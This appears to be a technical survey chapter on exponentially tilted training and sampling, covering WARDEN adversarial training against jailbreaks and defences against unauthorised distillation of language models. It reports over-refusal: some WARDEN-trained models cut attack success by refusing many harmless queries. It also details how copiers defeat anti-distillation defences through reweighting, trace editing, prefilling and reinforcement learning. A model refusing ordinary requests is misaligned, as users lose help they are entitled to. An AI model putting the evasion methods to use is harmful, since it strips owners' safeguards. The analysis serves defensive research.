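WARDEN, the method in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changes only these weights. An imaginary adversary chooses weights q on the training examples to raise the average loss, within a KL budget ρ from equal weights and with an extra penalty of κ per nat. The penalty adds κ to the multiplier β that the KL-budget dual attaches to each nat of divergence, so WARDEN trains the model to minimise

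min over β ≥ 0 of { βρ + (β + κ) log(average of exp(loss/(β + κ))) }.

Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(η × loss), with η = 1/(β + κ). The penalty κ keeps η from exceeding 1/κ.

The preferred version of WARDEN recomputes β at every step, using bisection to find the value at which the weights use exactly the full KL budget. If the weights stay within the budget even at β = 0, it uses the maximum strength, 1/κ. Another version learns β gradually along with the model.

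For a batch of four examples with losses 1, 1, 1 and 3 and a budget of 0.1 nats, η is about 0.46 if κ is small enough not to affect it, and the hard example gets 46% of the weight instead of 25%. If all the losses later shrink to a tenth of their size, the budget still produces the same weights, but a fixed η of 0.46 would give the hard example only 27%.

The tests used four models, four types of attack and 40 harmful prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark. They also used 40 harmless queries to check whether the models still helped with ordinary requests. The table compares WARDEN with its base method with equal weights.

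| Model and base method | How β is set | Attack success | Harmless queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | Recomputed | 44.12% to 20.63% | 97.5% to 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | Recomputed | 22.62% to 12.13% | 97.5% to 47.5% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | Recomputed | 10.00% to 5.75% | 100% to 95% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | Recomputed | 10.63% to 6.50% | 97.5% to 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Recomputed | 6.25% to 4.50% | 100% to 100% |
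| Llama-3-8B, CAT | Learned | 6.25% to 0% | 100% to 65% |

The Mistral result with CAPO is the strongest. All four types of attack succeeded less often, and direct harmful requests succeeded on 13 of the 40 prompts, down from 27. The model also kept its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

The Zephyr result and the second Llama-3 result look much worse once we count the harmless queries. A model can get an attack success rate of zero by refusing everything, and the Llama-3 model with a rate of zero answered only 26 of the 40 harmless queries. Some of the smaller improvements amount to one or two prompts. WARDEN reached an attack success rate of 4.50% from a retrained CAT baseline for Llama-3, but a publicly released CAT version already had a lower rate, 1.25%.

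How β was set made a large difference on Mistral with CAPO. Average attack success was 20.6% when β was recomputed, 36.9% when it was learned, and 53.6% when it was fixed at 5, which is worse than the 44% for equal weights. Recomputing moved β toward small values, so fixing it at 5 should give weights between equal weighting and the recomputed version, and a success rate between 21% and 44%. The higher result suggests that separate training runs may differ by about ten points, so a convincing comparison would need several runs of each version.

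### Mislabelled examples

Exponential weights magnify mistakes in the training data. A good model keeps getting a high loss on a mislabelled example, so that example keeps getting a large weight. Suppose 1% of examples are mislabelled and have a loss of 5, while the rest have a loss of 0.5. At a fixed tilting strength of 1, the mislabelled examples get 48% of the total weight.

A KL budget limits this damage. With a budget of 0.1 nats, that 1% of examples can receive at most about 8% of the total weight, however large their losses. In WARDEN's tests on Mistral, a budget of about 0.1 gave the lowest attack success, and larger budgets gave worse results. The paper suggests that larger budgets put too much weight on a few high-loss examples. This fits the objection, but it does not show that those examples were mislabelled, since putting too much weight on a few genuine attacks could have the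 same effect.

A negative tilt strength would protect against bad labels by giving high-loss examples less weight. But it would also give less weight to the rare attacks that robust training is meant to fix, because wrong labels and hard examples can both have high loss. A developer can instead have people check the most heavily weighted examples, which takes relatively little work because a strong positive tilt puts most of the weight on a few examples.

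## Copying a model from its outputs: the two-sided tilt, 2025 to 2026

Distillation means training one language model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Anyone with access to a model can do the same without its owner's permission, by sending it many prompts and training a student on the replies. The owner can respond by tilting the teacher away from the outputs a student would learn most from, while the copier can give those outputs more weight in training.

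### Why an owner might want outputs that teach little

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, distinguish two kinds of distillation. In logit-level distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probability for every possible token, which requires access to those probabilities. In sequence-level distillation, the student learns to make the teacher's finished text more likely, which requires only an ordinary user account. Reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before its answer, are especially useful to a copier because they show how to break a problem into steps.

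Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had collected over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It argues that competitors can copy a capability with a fraction of the time and money needed to develop it, and that the copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing bioweapons.

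An owner can hide a model's reasoning traces. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI shows only summaries of its o-series models' traces. But users then can't check the model's work, so an owner would prefer to keep showing traces that help users but make poor training data.

The owner could also alter outputs only for suspected copiers, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay propose. Legitimate users would notice the defence only if the owner wrongly suspected them. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) recommend the same approach in a joint advisory on copying by Chinese AI companies. Ngo and Chattopadhyay change the style of the reasoning, for example by adding digressions or jargon, and do not estimate how much a copier would learn from each output. The defences based on tilting need such an estimate as their score.

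### The value of a training example

Let θ be the student's weights, s(y) the probability it gives to an output y, and ℓ its loss on some task that the copier cares about. Training on y moves the weights a small distance α in the direction that raises log s(y). To first order, the loss on the task then changes by

α × ⟨gradient of ℓ, gradient of log s(y)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product of two vectors. The value of y as training data is therefore

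v(y) = -⟨gradient of ℓ, gradient of log s(y)⟩.

It is positive if training on y reduces the loss. Its average over the student's own outputs is exactly zero, because the gradient of log s(y) averages to zero under s. So, to first order, training the student on its own outputs does not change the loss on average.

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this measure as part of TracIn, a method for finding which training examples most influenced a model. Gradients change as a model learns, so TracIn adds up the inner products at several saved stages of training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that using only a few stages can make the estimate less accurate. This problem is worse for a defence that uses the gradients at a single stage.

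Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, used the same inner product to protect image classifiers, which return a probability for every label. They limited the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities instead of the KL divergence. The best defence under that limit moves as much probability as the budget allows to the label that misdirects the student most, taking it from the labels that misdirect the student least, so it isn't a tilt. The label that gains probability may have had zero probability under the original classifier, which isn't possible under a KL budget.

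### Antidistillation sampling

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, applied the idea to language models. The owner doesn't know which student the copier will train, so they use a stand-in, the proxy student. Suppose the teacher has written part of a reply and a is a possible next token. One training step on a would change the proxy's weights from θ to

θ⁺ = θ + α × (gradient of log s(a)),

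and would change its loss by Δ(a) = ℓ(θ⁺) - ℓ(θ). A positive Δ(a) means that training on the token makes the proxy worse at the task. Savani and colleagues want to raise the probability of such tokens.

Computing Δ directly would take a separate gradient and a separate evaluation of ℓ for every token in the vocabulary, at every position in the text. Savani and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They first divide Δ(a) by α and let α go to zero, which gives

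⟨g, gradient of log s(a)⟩, where g is the gradient of ℓ at θ.

The vector g is the same for every token, so one computation before any text is generated is enough. The inner product is also the rate at which log s(a) changes when the weights move in the direction g. For a small number δ, it is therefore approximately

D(a) = ( log s(a; θ + δg) - log s(a; θ) ) / δ.

Two runs of the proxy, one with its original weights and one with the shifted weights, now give D for every token at once. The next token then has probability proportional to

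p(a)^(1/T) × exp(λD(a)),

where p is the teacher's next-token distribution, T is the temperature and λ is the strength of the defence. Since D(a) is approximately minus the token's value, at temperature 1 this is the teacher's distribution tilted with strength -λ by that value.

The step δ must be large enough that rounding errors don't dominate, but small enough that the approximation holds. Savani and colleagues used 0.0001 and checked the method against exact derivatives on GPT-2 Large.

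In the following example, the next token completes a sum, and the proxy's only weights are its three logits for this position. The task loss ℓ is the negative log of the proxy's probability for the right answer.

| Token | Proxy's probability | Value | Teacher's probability | Probability after tilting, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.733 |
| Wrong answer | 0.50 | -0.32 | 0.04 | 0.120 |
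| Filler word | 0.30 | -0.12 | 0.06 | 0.147 |

For the right answer, a finite difference with δ = 0.01 also gives a value of 0.98. The tilt has a KL divergence of 0.11 nats from the teacher and lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 73%. In this example, the most instructive token is also the one the user wants. The defence can work with little loss to the user only where several continuations serve the user equally well and some teach less than others.

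The formula for D has another reading. Moving the weights along g raises the loss, so θ + δg is a slightly worse version of the proxy, and

exp(λD(a)) = ( worse proxy's probability / proxy's probability )^(λ/δ).

Antidistillation sampling therefore favours tokens to which a slightly worse student would assign higher probability. For one of the reasoning traces that Savani and colleagues print, λ was 0.00248, which makes the exponent large, at about 25. With that exponent, a token whose probability is 1% higher under the worse proxy becomes about 28% more likely relative to a token whose probability is the same under both proxies.

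Each new token requires two runs of the proxy as well as one of the teacher. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the proxy only during training. The proxy takes one temporary step that raises its loss on the teacher's traces. A small adapter attached to the teacher then learns to shift the teacher's probabilities toward those of the worsened proxy, while other terms in the adapter's objective keep them close to the original. When the model generates text, the adapter applies a token-level tilt without the proxy by adding a learned number to each token's logit, scaled by a strength between 0 and 1.

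### The distillation game

Antidistillation sampling assumes a student that trains on every output equally. Allouah and colleagues added a copier who chooses which outputs to emphasise. Their model has three distributions over outputs:

- the reference teacher p, which is the model without any defence
- the released teacher r, which is the model that users and copiers can reach
- the effective training distribution q, which is the mix of outputs that the student learns from after the copier has filtered or reweighted them.

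The student is a separate model, and q describes only its training data. The owner picks r and the copier then picks q:

minimise over r, maximise over q: average of v under q,

subject to KL(r||p) ≤ ε and KL(q||r) ≤ ρ.

Both divergences are averages over a fixed set of prompts. The owner's budget ε limits how much the defence may change the outputs, and the copier's budget ρ limits how selective the copier may be. With ρ = 0, q equals r and the student is passive. Keeping only the most valuable tenth of the outputs for each prompt requires ρ = log 10, or about 2.3 nats.

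A real copier can do more than reweight. Libon and colleagues describe copiers by how many queries they can send, how many distinct prompts they have and what the interface allows. Some can ask the same question repeatedly, or supply the first words of the reply. A copier can also edit the replies, for instance by deleting repeated passages. The released teacher might almost never write the edited text, so a KL budget describes such changes badly. Allouah and colleagues regard the leakage they measure as a lower bound, because a more capable copier can still reweight.

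The objective also treats value as additive, even though a student soon stops learning from a text it has seen many times. With no limit on ρ, a copier would therefore maximise the objective by training on only the most valuable output for each prompt. Limiting ρ partly corrects for this by keeping the training data varied.

### The two best responses

Allouah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed released teacher and a budget that binds, the copier's best choice is

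q*(y) ∝ r(y) exp(ηv(y)).

They also prove that the released teacher with the lowest average value is

r*(y) ∝ p(y) exp(-λv(y)).

The strengths η and λ are the same for every prompt and use up the budgets ρ and ε exactly.

Both results are cases of the earlier solution for one KL budget shared across many prompts, with the sign of v reversed for the owner. Kullback's identity gives a shorter proof when there are finitely many outputs. Let V(q) be the average value under q. Writing the identity for q and for q*, which uses the whole budget, and subtracting gives

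η( V(q*) - V(q) ) = ρ - KL(q||r) + KL(q||q*).

If q is within the budget, the right side is at least KL(q||q*), which is never negative and is zero only when q is q*. No other choice within the budget therefore does as well as q*. The same steps with a minus sign in front of v prove the owner's result:

λ( V(r) - V(r*) ) = ε - KL(r||p) + KL(r||r*).

Every other released teacher within the budget has a higher average value than r*.

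In practice, the copier has a finite set of outputs. Allouah and colleagues' algorithm gives each output in a training batch a weight proportional to exp(ηv). It recomputes v as the student learns, using the student's gradients and held-out problems.

### Two measures of value and two defences

The owner's best response turns any measure of value into a defence. With the gradient-based value it becomes

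r*(y) ∝ p(y) exp( λ⟨g, gradient of log s(y)⟩ ),

which is antidistillation sampling applied to whole replies.

Allouah and colleagues also propose a value that needs no gradients, the log-ratio of teacher to proxy student:

v(y) = log( p(y)/s(y) ).

It is high for outputs that the teacher finds much more likely than the proxy does, which may be where the teacher has something to teach. Substituting it into the owner's best response gives

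r*(y) ∝ p(y) exp(-λ log(p(y)/s(y))) = p(y)^(1-λ) s(y)^λ.

This is the geometric mixture used for copyright protection, with the proxy student in place of the safe model. Allouah and colleagues call it the product-of-experts defence and write γ for the weight on the proxy. It runs the proxy once per token, while antidistillation sampling runs it twice and also needs a gradient computed in advance.

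In the sum example, a mixture with γ = 0.33 gives a probability of 0.738 to the right answer, 0.124 to the wrong answer and 0.138 to the filler word. These are almost the same probabilities as under the gradient-based defence, because both measures give the right answer the highest value. The measures can differ on a reply that contains an obscure fact or an unusual phrase, because the log-ratio is high for anything the teacher has learned and the proxy has not, whether or not it helps with the copier's task.

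Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, give another reason to doubt the log-ratio. They trained five students on mathematical reasoning from eleven teachers and measured each trace's surprisal, the negative of the student's average log-probability per token. The results here are for one of those students, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5.

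| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Surprisal of its traces | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral-Small | 71.0% | 0.55 | 47.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 82.5% | 0.65 | 52.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4% | 1.36 | 42.7% |

Qwen-3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B are almost equally accurate, but the student learned much less from the GPT-OSS traces, which had far higher surprisal under the student. If the two teachers are about equally confident in their own text, the log-ratio wrongly ranks GPT-OSS-20B higher. Yang and colleagues conclude that good traces are unlikely under the student but made of tokens that it still ranks near the top. A measure based on this idea had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. Because the comparison is between whole teachers, it is weaker evidence about which of a single teacher's outputs are most instructive. Still, it suggests that a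 defence based on the log-ratio may use some of its KL budget to suppress text from which the student would have learned little.

### From whole replies to single tokens

The theorem applies to whole replies, but antidistillation sampling and the product-of-experts defence change one token at a time. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so both measures of value are also sums over tokens. The exact tilt multiplies each token's probability by exp(-λ × the token's value) and by the lookahead factor from the section on sampling, which accounts for the value still to come. Both defences leave out the lookahead factor.

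Suppose the teacher and the proxy each begin a reply with A or B with equal probability. A ends the reply. After B, the teacher continues with C 90% of the time and D 10% of the time, and the proxy does the reverse. With γ = 0.5, the token-level mixture picks B half the time, then C or D with equal probability. The exact mixture picks B only 37.5% of the time, because the two models assign different probabilities to what follows it. Both mixtures lower the average log-ratio from 0.879 to zero. The KL divergence from the teacher is 0.223 nats for the exact mixture and 0.255 for the token-level one, so the token-level mixture uses about 14% more of the owner's KL budget for the same protection.

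### Why the best responses do not solve the game

The owner's best response minimises the average value under r, which is what a passive student receives. An adaptive student receives q instead. If the owner tilts with strength -λ and the copier then tilts with strength η by the same value, the result is

q(y) ∝ p(y) exp( (η - λ)v(y) ).

A copier with η equal to λ therefore undoes the defence and trains on the reference teacher's distribution. With a larger η, the copier does better than a passive student of the undefended model. The cancellation is exact only if both sides assign the same value to each output. In practice, the owner relies on a proxy for the student, while the copier can use the real one.

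The owner moves first, so they should choose r with the copier's response in mind. Economists call this a leader-follower or Stackelberg game. Allouah and colleagues show in an appendix that an optimal pair of choices exists when there are finitely many prompts and outputs. They also use the dual for a KL budget to rewrite the game as

minimise over r and η > 0: ( ρ + average over prompts of log(average under r of exp(ηv)) ) / η.

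For a fixed η, the owner's problem is to minimise the average of the logarithm. The appendix goes no further, but the solution for a single prompt follows easily. The logarithm is an increasing function, so minimising it is the same as minimising

average of exp(ηv(y)) under r, subject to KL(r||p) ≤ ε.

This average is linear in r, so it is the original worst-case problem with exp(ηv) as the score and a minimum in place of the maximum. If the budget binds, the solution is

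r(y) ∝ p(y) exp( -μ exp(ηv(y)) ),

with μ chosen to use up the budget. The owner should tilt by exp(ηv) and not by v. If η is small, exp(ηv) is close to 1 + ηv, and the two tilts nearly coincide.

Suppose the scores 0, 1 and 3 in the earlier three-output model are the outputs' values v as training data, and η = 1. Tilting by v with strength -1 uses 0.0316 nats. Under that tilt, the average of exp(v) is (0.90 + 0.09 + 0.01)/0.9336, or 1.071, because the factors exp(-v) and exp(v) cancel. A tilt by exp(v) uses the same budget when μ is 0.546.

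| Released teacher | Ordinary | Odd | Rare | Average value, passive student | Average of exp(v) | Average value, student with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.120 | 1.346 | 0.630 |
| Tilt by v | 0.964 | 0.035 | 0.0005 | 0.0371 | 1.071 | 0.120 |
| Tilt by exp(v) | 0.962 | 0.038 | 0.0000003 | 0.0377 | 1.065 | 0.096 |

The tilt by exp(v) nearly eliminates the rare output, whose weight the copier would multiply by 20 before rescaling, and leaves slightly more of the odd output. This tilt is a little worse against a passive student and better against an adaptive one. Most of the protection comes from tilting at all, and the choice of score makes a small difference here. The choice matters more when the owner's budget is smaller. With a budget of 0.01 nats, the averages of exp(v) are 1.156 and 1.136.

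These figures are for a fixed η, but in the game the copier's budget ρ is fixed instead. The owner can solve the game by finding the best r for each η and then choosing the η with the lowest objective. Suppose ρ is 0.0513 nats, just enough for the copier to undo the tilt by v. The copier's average value is then 0.280 with no defence, 0.120 against the tilt by v, and 0.113 against the leader-follower solution, where η is about 1.17.

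### Many prompts

With several prompts, the owner minimises an average of logarithms, and the logarithms no longer drop out. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, so this is not a convex problem. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero gives

r(y) ∝ p(y) exp( -μ exp(ηv(y))/M ),

where M is the average of exp(ηv) under r for that prompt. The ratio exp(ηv)/M is also q(y)/r(y), the factor by which the copier raises the output's probability. The owner therefore tilts away from each output according to how much the copier would favour it. As with the nonlinear objectives discussed earlier, the score depends on the solution itself. Several distributions can satisfy this condition, and some of them are poor defences.

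Suppose two equally common prompts each have two equally likely outputs, one with value 0 and one with value 5. The copier has η = 1, and the owner has an average budget of 0.347 nats. Treating the prompts alike satisfies the condition, but spending the whole budget on one of them works better.

| Owner's choice | Valuable output, first prompt | Valuable output, second prompt | Average of the logarithms | Average value to the copier |
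|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50% | 50% | 4.31 | 4.97 |
| Equal budgets | 11% | 11% | 2.85 | 4.74 |
| Whole budget on the first prompt | 0% | 50% | 2.16 | 2.48 |

Reducing the valuable output's probability to 11% hardly hurts a copier who can multiply its odds by exp(5), or about 148, but removing the output completely leaves the copier nothing to amplify on that prompt.

This advantage depends on the copier being unable to change how often each prompt occurs. Otherwise, the copier would train mostly on the undefended prompt. If the copier's limit applies to prompts and outputs together, the owner instead minimises the logarithm of a single average of exp(ηv) across all prompts. That problem is convex, and its solution tilts every prompt by exp(ηv) with the same μ. In the example, the logarithm is 2.85 with equal budgets and 3.63 with the whole budget on one prompt, so equal budgets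 are now better.

Allouah and colleagues' theorem assumes fixed prompt frequencies, but their training algorithm compares each output with the others in its batch. Those outputs usually come from different prompts, so the student in their experiments can also shift weight between prompts. An owner who expects such a student should spread the defence across prompts.

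## How defences against copying fared in tests, 2025 to 2026

Tests of defences against copying measure the teacher's accuracy, which shows how much the defence harms ordinary users, and the student's accuracy after training, which shows how much the copier still gained. Most of these tests have used school and competition mathematics, where software can check the answers.

### Antidistillation sampling in 2025

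Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling, which tilts a teacher model's next-token probabilities away from tokens that would help a proxy student learn. The teacher was a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, the proxy was Qwen2.5-3B, and the real student was Llama-3.2-3B. The proxy and the real student came from different model families because, in practice, the teacher's owner would probably guess the copier's model wrongly. The test problems came from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH (competition problems).

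An owner can also spoil traces by raising the temperature, so Savani and colleagues used that as their baseline. Raising the temperature pushed the student below its accuracy before distillation only when the teacher's own accuracy had dropped to 20%. Antidistillation sampling did the same while the teacher still got 70% right. A milder setting kept the teacher at about 80% and, according to a talk by Savani and colleagues, lowered the student from 62% to about 45%.

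The 70% figure makes the defence look better than it is, because it measures only whether final answers are correct, not whether the reasoning is readable. One printed trace, from a teacher with 71% accuracy, begins with repetitions of the word "fiber" and a refusal to help with "painting charges", followed by a correct solution. Another, from a teacher with 28% accuracy, is mostly gibberish but still ends with the right number. A user who wanted to check the working would be much worse off than the accuracy suggests.

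The student's starting score is also an unreliable baseline. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) lists the same Llama model, before any training, at 0.8% on GSM8K in one table and 21.1% in another, probably because the prompt or answer format differed. "Below the starting level" can therefore mean very different things. A better measure is how far the student scores below one trained on the undefended teacher.

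### A student that favours the useful traces

Allouah and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with the same three models. They added the product-of-experts defence, which mixes the teacher with the proxy, and an adaptive student, which weights each trace by the exponential of its estimated value. The passive and adaptive students otherwise had identical training. They chose defence strengths to give the two defended teachers similar accuracy, and averaged the figures over three random seeds.

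| Benchmark | Defence | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.00 |
| GSM8K | Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.93 |
| GSM8K | Product of experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.64 |
| MATH | None | 62% | 15% | 15% | 1.00 |
| MATH | Antidistillation sampling | 61% | 9% | 13% | 3.85 |
| MATH | Product of experts | 60% | 9% | 13% | 2.33 |

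On GSM8K, antidistillation sampling lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points, and reweighting recovered about three quarters of that loss. Product of experts lowered it by 18 points, and reweighting recovered a little over half. Against the adaptive student, each defence reduced the owner's accuracy by five or six points and the copier's by between five and seven. Few owners would accept losing about as much accuracy as the copier, particularly when the defences also take extra computing time.

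Antidistillation sampling looks stronger than product of experts against a passive student. An adaptive student scores 2 points lower under product of experts, but that difference is about the size of its standard error, so the two defences are best treated as equal in that case.

Besides its weights, the adaptive student had the advantage of held-out problems, which it used to estimate the value of each trace. This could have inflated its score, but with an undefended teacher it did no better than the passive student. The weights seem to help mainly by steering training away from traces the defence has damaged. This fits the earlier result that a copier can cancel the owner's tilt.

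Simple filtering accounts for only part of the adaptive student's lead over the passive student. Allouah and colleagues removed every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row, then retrained the passive student. Its accuracy rose by 2.6 points under antidistillation sampling and 5.5 under product of experts. The adaptive student, trained on the unfiltered traces, was still 15.7 and 12.7 points ahead.

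The MATH results show the same pattern but are much less certain. Allouah and colleagues found that a student trained on questions and answers without reasoning scored 11% on MATH, and one trained on undefended traces scored only 15%, so the defences had about four points to protect. On GSM8K, questions and answers alone gave 3%, so the traces mattered a great deal. On MATH, the gap between passive and adaptive students is nearly three standard errors for antidistillation sampling, but little more than one for product of experts.

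### Why the adaptive figure is a lower bound

The adaptive student in these experiments did not choose its prompts, ask for more replies or edit the text, so its score is a lower bound on what a more capable copier could recover. Its reweighting was also limited, because each batch held only six traces, and putting all the weight on one of them uses just log 6, or about 1.8 nats, of the copier's KL budget.

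The bound applies only to this teacher, student and set of problems, so we can't use it to estimate how much a copier would recover from a frontier model on, for example, a long programming task.

### Readable traces and a strong proxy

Allouah and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to grade traces from 1 to 5 on whether a reader could identify and check each step. Product of experts produced more high-scoring traces than antidistillation sampling on both benchmarks and stayed closer to the undefended teacher. Blind human ratings of 30 traces differed from Claude's by 0.4 points on average, close enough to trust the ranking. The product-of-experts traces were often much shorter, and some reached the answer by a different valid route.

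This is the best argument for product of experts, but the choice of models made the test easy. On GSM8K the mixture gave the proxy more influence than the teacher, raising the proxy's probabilities to the power 0.65 and the teacher's to 0.35. That did little harm because the proxy was already good. Javaheri and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-3B at 75% on GSM8K and 60% on problems from MATH with no further training. The test settings differ, but the undefended teacher scored only 62% on MATH. A company defending a frontier model would have to mix it with a far weaker model, and its users would probably notice the drop in quality.

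Changing the proxy affected the two defences differently. When Allouah and colleagues switched to a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, antidistillation sampling at its old strength cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K to 21%. At about half that strength, the teacher recovered to 82%, while the passive student scored 40% and the adaptive student 52%. Product of experts remained usable without adjustment, though the teacher fell to 78%, and the passive student scored 45% and the adaptive student 53%. An owner would have to retune antidistillation sampling for each new proxy.

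### What counts as breaking a defence

Whether a defence works depends on what the copier can do, which most papers do not state. Libon and colleagues want every claim about a defence to specify the limits on the copier's queries, prompts and interface access. Their scheme does not limit local computing, because an API provider cannot control it. They tested antidistillation sampling on GSM8K with the original models and 5,231 prompts, at strengths that left the teacher at least 70% accurate.

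The original evaluation allowed one query per prompt and no editing. Libon and colleagues kept the query limit but deleted repeated passages from the traces before training. That change alone raised the student above its undistilled accuracy at every strength in the range, which removes the most striking part of the 2025 result. Deleting passages seems to have helped more than Allouah and colleagues' filter, perhaps because it kept the sound parts of damaged traces instead of discarding whole traces.

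Asking again after a wrong answer added little when the total number of queries stayed the same. With twice as many queries as prompts, the student almost fully recovered at the three mildest defence strengths. When the copier could also supply the start of the reply, the student gained about five more points, and with enough queries it nearly matched a student of the undefended teacher at every strength tested. Anthropic removed this option from its models starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but DeepSeek still offers it.

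Libon and colleagues suggest that a fair test should allow as many queries as an honest user would need to get a right answer, since the defence makes honest users retry too. If every prompt had a 70% chance of success, this would be 1/0.7, or about 1.4 queries per prompt. If some prompts were harder than others but the average accuracy were the same, the number would be higher, because 1/x is convex. With this allowance, the student recovered almost completely at the defence's stronger settings, where users have to retry most.

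This argument is persuasive for tasks with an answer key. A copier who wants good essays or legal advice has no easy way to tell which replies to request again, and none of these experiments covers that case.

### Reinforcement learning after distillation

Javaheri and colleagues argue that a company that copies a model would probably then train the student by reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers. In their experiments, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone for every base model but one, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning usually did best. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, averaged 20% on three mathematics benchmarks after distillation, 24% after reinforcement learning and 31% after both.

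They then checked whether the damage from antidistillation sampling persists after the extra training. They set the defence so that the teacher lost 10%, 30% or 86% of its accuracy, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Traces used for distillation | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before RL | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after RL | Llama-3.2-3B, before RL | Llama-3.2-3B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
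| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Defended, teacher loses 10% | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Defended, teacher loses 30% | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Defended, teacher loses 86% | 13.1% | 34.3% | not tested | not tested |

For the small Qwen student, reinforcement learning closed the gap at the two milder settings, which Javaheri and colleagues present as breaking the defence. But the student that skipped distillation reached 40.3%, against 40.6% for the one trained on undefended traces. After reinforcement learning, then, even undefended traces added only 0.3 points, which left the defence almost no advantage to prevent. A similar run elsewhere in the paper ended at 41.6%, so differences of a point or less are probably noise.

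The Llama student is the more informative case, because undefended traces gave it an advantage of 3.6 points after reinforcement learning. With the defence, students finished two to three points below the student that had never seen the teacher's traces. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that antidistillation sampling can sometimes work, but suggest that these students may simply have had a worse teacher. They add that weaker settings had no clear effect on the student and that no company would give up a tenth of its model's accuracy. That loss of accuracy is a good reason not to deploy the defence, but it does not support the paper's title, at least for this student.

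Distillation raised the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made the student more reliable on problems it could sometimes solve. A copier may therefore need only a few rough examples of how to solve a hard problem. That would make partial defences less valuable than they appear from accuracy measured straight after distillation, though the Llama result shows that this does not always happen.

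### Rewriting, detectability and trained defences

An owner can also let the model reason normally and rewrite the trace afterwards, as Ma and colleagues' 2026 method does. Allouah and colleagues report that this method raised the teacher's GSM8K accuracy from 88.8% to 91.6% and cut the Llama student's from 57.7% to 8.6%, with little extra computation. They also examined the 5,231 rewritten traces that Ma and colleagues had released, and found that the median length had fallen from 240 words to two and that 72% of the traces had five words or fewer. The student learned little because the traces contained hardly any reasoning, which also makes them uninformative to users. An owner could get much the same effect by showing only the answer.

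A defence that the copier can recognise is easier to get around. Hartman and colleagues designed TraceGuard, which Libon and colleagues describe, with this in mind, and its tests measure whether someone can tell that a trace has been altered. Antidistillation sampling does badly on this measure at high strengths, where readers can easily spot the damage. But in Allouah and colleagues' filtering test, a filter that found the crude faults recovered only a few points, while the value estimates recovered far more. A defence could therefore pass a detectability test and still fail against a copier who measures how much each trace helps.

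Owners can also build the defence into the teacher. DOGe, by Li and colleagues, retrains the teacher's final layer to move its outputs away from those of a proxy student. Fang and colleagues learn a matrix that transforms the teacher's logits, a method closely related to the logit adapters described earlier. Their tests gave the copier access to token probabilities, which most tests do not. According to Allouah and colleagues, nobody has tested either defence against a student that reweights its data, so the published results for both are comparable only with the passive column above.

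### How the defenders reply

Critics sometimes overstate what the inventors of these defences claim. Savani and colleagues called their paper a proof of concept, and in the talk they conceded that a copier could probably get around the method with filters. Allouah and colleagues, who invented product of experts, conclude that strong distillation remains hard to stop and that no defence is best when cost and readability are also considered. They add that an owner could combine methods, such as by sampling from the mixture and then rewriting the trace.

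One could also argue that a leaky defence is worth using because it makes copying more expensive. If the copier needs twice as many queries, the bill doubles and the owner has more activity to detect. Libon and colleagues answer that a defence with unstated limits can be worse than none, because companies and regulators may rely on it and stop looking for something better. Both points seem right, and they conflict only if the owner claims that the defence does more than make copying more expensive.

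### What companies say they do

AI companies say they instead hide their most useful outputs and try to catch copiers. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that developers authorise some distillation, for example to adapt a model to the life sciences. A company therefore has to distinguish permitted copying from unauthorised copying, which it cannot do by tilting every output uniformly.

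Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, gives early evidence that new methods have cut the data harvested by copiers by around 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports the same range as a 10- to 100-fold reduction and attributes it to safeguards that restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports that the safeguards include classifiers with fewer than 0.1% false positives, although customers may still have to pay for a request that a classifier wrongly blocks.

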